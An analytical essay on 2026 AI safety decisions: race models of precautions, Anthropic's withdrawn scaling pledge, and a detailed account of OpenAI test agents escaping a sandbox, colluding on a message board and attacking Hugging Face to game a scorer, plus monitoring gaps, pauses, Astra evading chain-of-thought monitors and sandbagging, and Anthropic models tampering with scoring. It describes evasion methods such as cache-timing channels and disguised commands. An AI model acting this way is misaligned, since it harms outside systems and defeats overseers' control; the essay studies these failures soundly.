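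Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader takes precautions *s*, the rival can overtake it only by taking slightly less than *s* − *d*, so winning is worth about *s* − *d* to the rival. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the rival, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, so the rival holds back as long as *s* is no more than *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader can take precautions of up to 0.5 without being overtaken. With the same lead, that limit falls to 0.3 if the rival regards losing as no better than a disaster (*e* = 1). With a lead of 0.6 and enmity of 0.6, the leader can be completely safe.

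Armstrong and colleagues also find that danger can grow with the number of teams and with how much they know about one another's capabilities. This doesn't contradict the two-firm example, where firms benefit from knowing that a rival has paused. A firm has reason to hurry when it knows that a rival is close behind, but not when it knows that the rival has stopped.

The model assumes one race with one winner, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that precautions always slow a team down. Under these assumptions, a team that drops out can only leave the outcome to others, which favours staying in. In reality, several companies repeatedly release AI models, and each can cause harm. Some precautions also cost little, as Anthropic's classifiers now do.

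Anthropic's argument also depends on how other companies use its safety research, because they might respond to better safeguards by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman modelled drivers as trading off safety against faster travel, and estimated that riskier driving had almost completely offset the benefits of mandatory safety devices in American cars. Others have disputed the size of the effect, but the mechanism could apply to AI developers, who also choose how much risk to take with a technology.

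Suppose a developer gains 20 for each unit of capability, the chance of disaster is 0.1% times the square of its capability, and a disaster would cost it 1,000. It does best at a capability of 10, where the chance of disaster is 10%. Now a rival publishes a safeguard that halves the chance of disaster at every level of capability. The developer now does best at a capability of 20, which leaves it better off but exposes everyone else to a 20% chance of disaster, twice what it was before.

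This result is extreme because the example assumes that each unit of capability remains equally valuable and that risk rises faster than capability. The chance of disaster would fall to 7.2% if technical limits kept the developer to a capability of 12, and to 5% if a rule kept it to 10. Anthropic's old pledge was roughly this kind of rule, because it tied how far the company could go to the safeguards it had. Safety research and limits on capability can therefore work better together than either does alone, which weakens the case for giving up the limit to continue the research.

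### A pledge that holds when it is costly

Critics objected more to the damage that withdrawing the pledge did to Anthropic's credibility than to the company's view of the competition. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance, but argues that people had relied on its promises and that breaking them made future cooperation harder, both with Anthropic and between other developers and governments. In his second post on the policy, he calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

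Credibility matters in the two-firm example if *m* is 20, because a rival will pause only if it thinks Anthropic is at least 50% likely to do so too. Anthropic can give the rival that confidence by keeping its promise even when doing so is against its interests. The rival learns little if Anthropic keeps the promise only while that is easy, since it already expected as much. If *m* is above 40, credibility matters less, because even a perfectly trustworthy promise wouldn't persuade a self-interested rival to pause.

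Karnofsky replies that rigid promises can make a company less safe when it has guessed wrong about the future. They can take up its best safety staff's time, encourage people to follow the letter of a rule they think unreasonable, and turn colleagues against safety work. He worries, for example, that ASL-3 led Anthropic to focus so much on protecting model weights that it may have neglected ordinary security improvements. He wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain", which is close to the budget account.

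But his own account of the policy's history also supports the critics. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something close to the old policy. Building and running the classifiers needed help from people across the company, many of whom had other priorities, and a clear requirement got them to cooperate. The difference between ASL-3 and the next level seems to be that staff could see how to reach ASL-3. This is a good reason to set achievable intermediate requirements, but it doesn't show that the company had to give up binding ones.

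Critics can also argue that a company may persuade others to pause by pausing first. In the example, a company that pauses gets −50 if its rival follows and −120 if it doesn't, compared with −100 if neither pauses. Pausing first is therefore worthwhile if the chance of persuading the rival is above 2/7, or about 29%. If *m* is above 40, the rival has no self-interested reason to follow, but the pause could still work by persuading a government to impose one on everybody.

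Companies can strongly influence each other, according to Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after hearing this from a few people. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and most of the frameworks METR compared included conditions for halting development.

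But a company gives up much less by publishing a framework than by stopping work, so these examples are weak evidence about whether rivals would follow a pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that a company that stays at the front to set an example also encourages its rivals to race.

Karnofsky thinks a lone pause would probably backfire while the evidence of danger remains ambiguous, because people would see it as crying wolf. He expects a long period in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. But he accepts that pausing alone to "sound the alarm" might one day be the best option, so he and the critics disagree mainly about who should decide when to do it. A threshold set in advance would have guided that decision under the old pledge, but Anthropic will now have to make the judgement while its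 rivals are still releasing models.

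## The Hugging Face incident and the testing OpenAI left unmonitored

Deciding when a warning is serious enough to stop work is also hard on a much smaller scale. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff learned that AI agents being tested were misusing a server in the company's research network, and advised that the test could continue. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test left their test environment and attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI learned of the attack about a week after it ended.

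OpenAI already had monitors that look for this kind of behaviour, but it hadn't run them on these tests. It had chosen to monitor other work that it considered riskier.

### A test with the safeguards switched off

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most a model could do. It also let some agents reason for far longer than customers' agents can. Most of the harm came from a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups, and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

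Developers are supposed to draw out a model's full ability in this way, but pushing a model harder while its safeguards are off makes the test more dangerous. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the misbehaviour when they reasoned for longer and when their tasks were harder.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. OpenAI could have removed all 198, but developers need hard tasks to see when a new model can do something earlier models couldn't, and it is difficult to tell a very hard task from an impossible one.

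OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them.

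### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
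| 4–6 July | Agents overloaded the server, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Took the server offline and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions |
| 7 July | The rebuilt server was running | Restarted the cybersecurity tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and, from 11 July, attacked Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a breach | Asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its own data |
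| 19–21 July | A security tool raised another alert | Stopped the tests, traced the attack to its own agents and disclosed this publicly |

On 27 June the responders worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems, but this information didn't reach the people who needed it. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the message board existed.

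Those leaders acted on what they knew by withdrawing a login the agents had shared and blocking the flaws the agents had used. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, so the repair must have looked sound. But OpenAI had fixed only the server, and the models still behaved as before. Agents found another way to the internet within about a day of the tests restarting.

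The advice of 27 June is harder to judge, because OpenAI reports it without the reasoning. Suppose stopping the run would have set work back by one day, and an escape would set OpenAI back by 100 days through investigation, repairs and delayed research. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of an escape is above 1%. Staff who had just found agents using a server as a route to other systems would have struggled to defend a lower estimate. This calculation also leaves out the damage to Hugging Face. But if similar alerts had nearly always turned out to be harmless, the staff may have had good reason to think the chance was small.

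When the attack ended, OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test. Agents kept working inside OpenAI's research network until 19 July, and this activity set off the alert, not anything they had done to Hugging Face.

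### Where the monitors ran

OpenAI's monitors check a model's chain of thought and actions for signs of misbehaviour. Before July, OpenAI had described this technique as a practical safeguard that it was using on its frontier reasoning models and on agents working inside the company.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the gap. The company did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It concentrated on internal deployments of its frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning (RL) runs, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. It considered these the riskiest because they can combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors covered most internal use of coding agents and many of the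 frontier RL runs, but not the evaluations involved in the incident.

This fits the budget account, in which a developer puts limited protection where it thinks the risk is highest. Monitoring did work in at least one place where OpenAI had chosen to use it. When OpenAI gave some of its staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods, they noticed unwanted behaviour that its earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring.

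But ExploitGym should have ranked near the top by OpenAI's own criteria. OpenAI gave tools to models that were very good at hacking and asked them to hack. The main reason to consider the test safe was that the agents were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had checked the barriers meant to block that access, but the agents got through by finding flaws that nobody knew about. A developer testing whether a model can find unknown flaws shouldn't rely on a barrier that fails if the model finds one.

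OpenAI could probably have afforded to monitor these tests too. If cybersecurity tests accounted for 2% of the computing OpenAI used to run models internally, monitoring them at the 20% overhead of its newer system would have added 0.4% to that total. The 2% is a guess, and the true share may have been higher because these tests involved long reasoning, but even if it was 10%, monitoring would have added only 2%.

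Monitoring also wouldn't have spoiled the measurement. A monitor can watch an agent without changing its score, unlike a classifier that blocks hacking, which makes a hacking test useless. Monitoring might even have made the results more reliable, because the agents had found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. METR understood that OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its answer, so this cheating would have succeeded. An unmonitored test could have misled OpenAI about how capable the model was.

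A mistaken ranking of risks explains the gap better than the idea that developers choose safeguards to satisfy an audience. That idea partly fits, since a test that no customer would see had far fewer layers of protection than OpenAI's public products. But OpenAI did monitor most of its internal coding agents, which outsiders couldn't see either.

### Whether the production safeguards would have helped

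OpenAI argues that the safeguards it uses in production would have flagged the activity as unsafe. That is probably true, but some of those safeguards could not have been used in this test. The classifiers that screen customers' requests would have flagged the hacking that the agents were supposed to do along with the unsafe activity.

OpenAI's standard product instructions are more relevant because they tell a model to stay within its task but leave it free to attempt that task. In preliminary experiments, using these instructions and the software that runs the model in OpenAI's products could reduce attempts to compromise systems outside the task to less than 1% of their earlier rate, at almost no cost.

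It still might not have prevented an escape on this scale. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them, and a hundredfold reduction would have left seven. One agent started the main message board, and most of the others joined after finding it. A lower rate at the start might therefore have prevented the whole attack, but a developer couldn't count on that.

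A third safeguard, called auto-review, has a second model check risky actions before they happen. It can therefore stop an action, unlike a monitor that raises an alert afterwards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested.

OpenAI's strongest claim is that the chain-of-thought monitoring system it used in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Detection was fairly easy because many of the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One that refused to join described the activity as "clearly infrastructure hacking". However, by August OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitoring better at recognising such behaviour, so the result may overstate how well its July monitors would have performed.

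The two investigations also differ on how well agents could hide what they did. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its monitors and scorers use. Both could be right if METR's transcripts and OpenAI's logs recorded the commands differently. If both recorded them the same way, a monitor that relied on the listed commands could have missed some of what the agents did, although the agents discussed these tricks openly in their reasoning.

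An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. The alert of 27 June came 14 days before the attack on Hugging Face, which was much more notice than the day or so that OpenAI claims for its monitors. Monitors running since May might have given even more. But the on-call staff let the test continue even though they had the June alert and a correct explanation of it. OpenAI has since told responders to pause an activity after any alert of the most serious kind unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

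### What two employees had warned about

On 29 September the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives by email, months before the incident, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures in response. The report also appeared in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) and in DT Next, an Indian newspaper.

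OpenAI staff also told the Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security. They said Sam Altman was not closely involved. This is the most specific public account of who was responsible, but it doesn't show who decided which tests to monitor.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company was committed to safety, took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" in improving security and said OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development. He did not deny the email exchange in the comments the Times printed.

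The Times had seen messages containing the warnings, which makes its account stronger than one based only on memory. But it paraphrased the messages and didn't name the executives, models or tests. The employees were anonymous because they weren't authorised to speak, so readers can't tell how much they knew about the company's other reasons. Executives at a large company presumably receive many warnings, and we are more likely to hear about the ones that came true. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as it disclosed in the article, which is a reason to treat its account with care but not to dismiss messages that its reporters had read.

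### Which explanation fits the evidence

One explanation is that OpenAI set a reasonable priority that turned out to be wrong. This is easy to defend for the period before late May, when the tests ran in an environment that OpenAI had checked, and coding agents with access to real company systems may well have looked more dangerous. It is harder to defend after 26 May, because somebody at OpenAI had seen that the environment wasn't secure, and by 27 June the security responders knew it too. A good ranking of risks that relied on the environment being secure should have changed once OpenAI learned that it wasn't. OpenAI could support this explanation by showing that the people who decided what to monitor never heard about either warning.

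That would mean the main failure was in escalation, the explanation best supported by OpenAI's own records. The company admits that weaknesses in how it passed on and responded to early warnings contributed to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the technical report. Outside researchers also had trouble getting warnings to the right people. When the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit security group, reported a flaw that could expose users' private chats, the right engineers saw the report only after one of the group's analysts directly contacted Stuckey and friends at the company.

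Poor escalation is also a convenient explanation for executives, because it blames procedures. If the Times account is right, a complaint about weak monitoring did reach them, so poor escalation can't be the whole explanation. The executives may have known that OpenAI was monitoring its tests poorly without knowing that agents had already got out. In that case, they made a bad decision about monitoring, and poor escalation kept them from learning how bad it was.

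The employees' account is the only direct evidence of production pressure. The restart on 7 July, two days after responders found that the server was compromised, is consistent with their account. But the prototype behind most of the attack was never going to be released, so a launch date explains haste in testing it less well than haste in testing GPT-5.6 Sol. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed escapes from their own tests, which could mean that the whole industry was in a hurry or that everyone had underestimated what the models could do. Staff may also have got used to agents misbehaving, as in Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, without anyone consciously choosing speed over safety. A written reason from 27 June or 7 July would help to distinguish these possibilities. A release date in it would suggest pressure, while a reference to earlier harmless alerts would suggest that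 staff had got used to misbehaviour.

OpenAI's training methods were partly at fault. When the company reviewed a training run that contributed to the prototype, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch, and that more of them had shared data with other agents without permission. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour because it led to correct answers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who now leads a research non-profit, told the Times that OpenAI seemed to have had very bad security and "sloppy model training practices".

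Bad training can explain why the agents tried to get out, but not why OpenAI let the tests continue after they had. It is unclear whether OpenAI's monitors, which covered "many" of its frontier RL runs, covered this training run. If they did and missed the trend, running them on ExploitGym might have helped less than OpenAI suggests. If they didn't, the gap in coverage began during training, in a category of work that OpenAI itself had put among the riskiest.

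The agents' instructions would also be useful evidence, but OpenAI left them out of its report, as Forlini points out. If OpenAI told the agents to stay within the test environment, they disobeyed a clear limit. If it only told them to solve the task, a sentence or two of better instructions might have prevented much of the harm, as OpenAI's experiments with its product instructions suggest.

The available evidence suggests that OpenAI's first choice was defensible, but that it failed to revise that choice when it learned more. Pressure to release on time may explain that failure, but two anonymous accounts and a quick restart don't prove it.

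METR's investigation can't settle the matter, because it examined the agents' behaviour, not the company's decisions. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI set the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to the conclusions. METR was also aware that harsh findings might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and says this affected some of its editing but not its main conclusions.

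METR has since called for fuller investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. To choose between the explanations in this case, investigators would also need the on-call records from June, the reasons for the July restart and the employees' dated emails.

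## What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in the summer and autumn of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work before any outsider had investigated the July attack. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, it shut down a service it used to run programs during training on 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research systems. Over the next three months it paused frontier training twice and held back a model it had planned to release. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems during tests, stopped some evaluations and training. It had already halted other work in the spring.

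| Work that stopped | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | From about 20 July; many Astra runs were still stopped on 18 August | A move to better isolated systems |
| OpenAI: RL training of models meant for release | Two weeks | Hardened systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Tests on smaller runs and more evidence of good behaviour |
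| OpenAI: RL training and internal use of frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | Repairs after its own agents attacked the systems |
| Anthropic: changes to its RL training tasks | About a month from April | New specifications and a fresh check of every repaired task |
| Anthropic: most new product features | From April; most teams had finished by early summer | Separate criteria for each team |
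| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Over by 31 August | New rules for isolation, instructions and monitoring |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL tasks | Several weeks, longer for some | A new classifier, and manual review for some |

In every row, the company itself decided when it had met the condition.

### How OpenAI brought its work back

OpenAI quickly restored a limited way for models to run code, then went through the halted work one item at a time. It moved safety and alignment research (work on making models behave as intended) to the new systems first, which made sense because that research could produce the evidence OpenAI needed to restart everything else.

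OpenAI held back its largest RL run while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale. If the run had been ready to start on 20 July, it was delayed by 39 days. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, after the largest had restarted, so size and risk didn't fully determine the order in which it restarted runs. The company may have put its engineers on the most valuable run first.

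OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Astra's training used more than 100,000 graphics processors, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If a two-week pause left 100,000 processors idle, the loss would be about $67 million at $2 per processor-hour. The real figure was probably lower, because OpenAI could use the processors for other work. The delay may have hurt OpenAI more than the lost computing time, because two weeks is 29% of the roughly seven weeks for which a leading model typically stays ahead.

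Monitoring uses computing for as long as it continues. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the inference computing being monitored, which is the computing a model uses to produce its reasoning and actions, though the figure varies a good deal between kinds of work. The increase for a whole training run is smaller because only part of the run's computing is inference. If a model's attempts at tasks take up 60% of the computing and updates to the model take up the rest, monitoring adds 12% to the total. On the same hardware, a 100-day run would then take 112 days. Three such runs would take 36 extra days, more than the 25 days that OpenAI's two pauses in RL training lasted in total.

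The system begins with activation probes, which check every token the model produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger models that examine the reasoning and the full sequence of actions. Since the probes add almost no overhead, these later stages must account for nearly all of the 20%. OpenAI made this monitoring compulsory for RL training and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers all tool use.

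OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent might have about an hour before anyone has to decide how to respond. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July attack through the new system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped. An hour's delay would have been short enough in that attack, because the agents took more than a day to breach Hugging Face, but a faster attack could be over within the hour.

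The rule also shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to continue, who now has to establish that the activity isn't dangerous. In June, someone who wanted to stop the ExploitGym run had to persuade colleagues that it was. Barkett and colleagues saw the same pattern in *Challenger* and the other disasters they studied.

### Astra's Critical rating and its release

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on Astra because the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing work on a model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI made clear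 at the time that it would eventually release the model.

The company confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws in V8, a program that runs the code in web pages. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

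OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming the rating, at first to a limited number of organisations. It restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to use a programme called Daybreak Blue to extend access to people defending computer systems. It also warned that its extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

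OpenAI's case for releasing a Critical model rested partly on better refusals. In its jailbreak tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 41% for Sol. An attacker with ten different jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, would still have a 59% chance of succeeding with at least one. OpenAI therefore still needed its classifiers, account monitoring and access limits.

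OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat what other models had done to Hugging Face. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting targets outside the assignment. Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after these targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a company will train hard against a failure it has just suffered, so good results on that scenario may be weaker evidence of how a model will behave in the next one.

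Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI stresses that these were adversarial tests and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But the company had just decided to run a monitoring system that reads chains of thought and uses about a fifth as much computing as the work it monitors. That system works less well when a model can leave its reasoning out of the chain of thought.

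OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed safety tests. This probably cost the company more than the August delay, since it gave up a planned launch. OpenAI didn't stop the whole product line, and it published safety documentation for GPT-6.1 Terra in October.

### The second pause

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a model in training got onto the internet. It exploited a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses, and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

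This escape was far smaller than July's, but OpenAI responded much more strongly than it had to the warnings in May and June. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the company halted RL training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. The wider monitoring had evidently worked, and the people who received the warning acted on it. But the escape showed that the August repairs had left at least one way to escape.

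OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents attack its own defences. After July it had cut many of the links between its research systems and the internet but kept some for services such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company's finding that its agents discovered vulnerabilities "in almost every one of these services". Some agents escaped the virtual machines meant to contain them. Others communicated across barriers by changing data in a processor's cache, its fast short-term memory, and timing how long the data took to load.

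The search also helped people outside the company by finding a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much web software. Attackers could have exploited the flaw to run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers have since released fixed versions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and now trains frontier models without live internet access. It built an "offline world" of stored web pages so that agents can practise browsing without accessing real websites. OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and most evaluations, so the rule may hinder its work little in the long run. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't explained what improvements would justify restoring access. Caution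 makes sense because, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, explains, models in development may not have finished their safety training.

When a search finds flaws in almost every service, a developer can estimate how many it missed by having two teams search the same system independently. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 different flaws between them, so about 5 remain undiscovered. A developer could promise to resume only when this estimate fell below a set number. It would have to use different models or methods for the two teams, because teams that search in similar ways find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too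 low.

OpenAI's own result, which Asianet Newsable quotes, was less exact. The company had found no easy way for agents to get online without the monitors detecting it. Agents might still get online by a difficult route, or by an easy one that the monitors would detect. Relying on monitors for the easy routes is reasonable only if staff respond as quickly as they did in September.

### Safety cases before training continues

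While its training was still stopped, OpenAI proposed a stricter procedure for starting it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier RL run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety cases come from industries where failures can be deadly, and that they address whether to deploy a system. OpenAI wants to apply them earlier, while the model is still being trained inside a research cluster.

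A safety case is harder to write for a system that is still changing. An aircraft manufacturer can test a finished design, but an RL run is meant to give the model abilities it didn't have when the run was approved. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November it counted them among the processes it had introduced.

The guidelines cover how to train, contain and monitor a model. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes several of them. Under the guidelines, developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise tests, and block a run that exceeds set limits. The programs that score a model's work shouldn't have access to its chain of thought, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing. Developers should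 also keep records that agents can't alter. The guidelines apply only to RL training, not to internal use or public release.

OpenAI also proposed giving several senior managers a veto over each training run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers of the safety case. The managers running the training would be held accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incident. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time.

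If each of three managers has a 30% chance of approving an inadequate safety case, and their mistakes are independent, all three will approve it 2.7% of the time. The true figure would be higher, because they would all be reading the same document and working for the company that wants to train the model. Holding research leaders accountable for incidents could help, since it gives the people under the most deadline pressure a personal reason to look for faults. But it could also tempt them to describe an incident as minor.

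### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's first halt of the year came in April, before any of the summer's incidents had become public. RL training uses environments, which each combine a task with the software and scoring the model needs to practise it. By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating or set impossible tasks. Some runs had also accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the system and flagged more than 10% of the environments as defective. It reinstated the defective environments only after repairing them.

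To find out what such defects can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that other models had cheated in or could have cheated in. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems, tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It had behaved much better before this training. The experiment is good evidence that defective tasks can cause serious misbehaviour. It probably overstates the effect in a normal run, where sound environments would outnumber defective ones, but it makes a month's freeze look worthwhile.

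In the same month Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Some researchers also left training work to help. If the 150 engineers stayed for an average of three months, the company gave up about 37 engineer-years of product work. Each team had to meet exit criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic calls the criteria strict but does not list them in its post, so outsiders can't judge whether the teams finished the work or went back because the allotted time had run out.

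These efforts did not cover the evaluations in which the next problem arose. In July Anthropic discovered that its models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations run on a partner's systems. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a mistake in the settings had left them connected. Anthropic had monitored some risky evaluations live but had generally reviewed only samples of the records afterwards. It had put a great deal of staff time into security but, like OpenAI, had left a gap in the testing.

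Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. Before the evaluations resumed, it built a classifier that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. Outside testers had to isolate their systems, check that every task was solvable, monitor the model live and tell it explicitly what it was allowed to do. Anthropic now recommends telling the model "You should not access the internet" instead of telling it that it has no access, because a model told it has no access may treat any real website it reaches as simulated.

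Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. By 31 August most RL training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or a better classifier. Anthropic had found that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so it was tightening the rules for dismissing warnings.

A later Anthropic assessment gave more evidence on whether these conditions were adequate. Anthropic tested models in a simulation of one incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the trials, and its successors Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. A separate monitor that reads the chain of thought after the event would have missed the original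 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

Anthropic therefore restarted its evaluations mainly because it had improved containment and monitoring, before it had models it could rely on not to attack. This is defensible for cybersecurity tests, since testers need to see what a dangerous model does, but it makes safety depend entirely on the barriers, as it did at OpenAI in July. Anthropic's pre-release tests had also given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

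### Why they were willing to stop

OpenAI has explained its summer pause in two ways. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the company's Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level. Yet in September OpenAI wrote that it had paused RL training after the Hugging Face incident, acting on its commitment to slow or stop when it couldn't make a system safe.

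The incident was probably the first cause of the pause, because OpenAI closed its training service on 20 July, 18 days before it announced that Astra might be Critical. The possible Critical rating then gave OpenAI a reason to keep the most sensitive work stopped and to monitor Astra more widely. In September, an escape was enough to cause a pause without a new capability rating.

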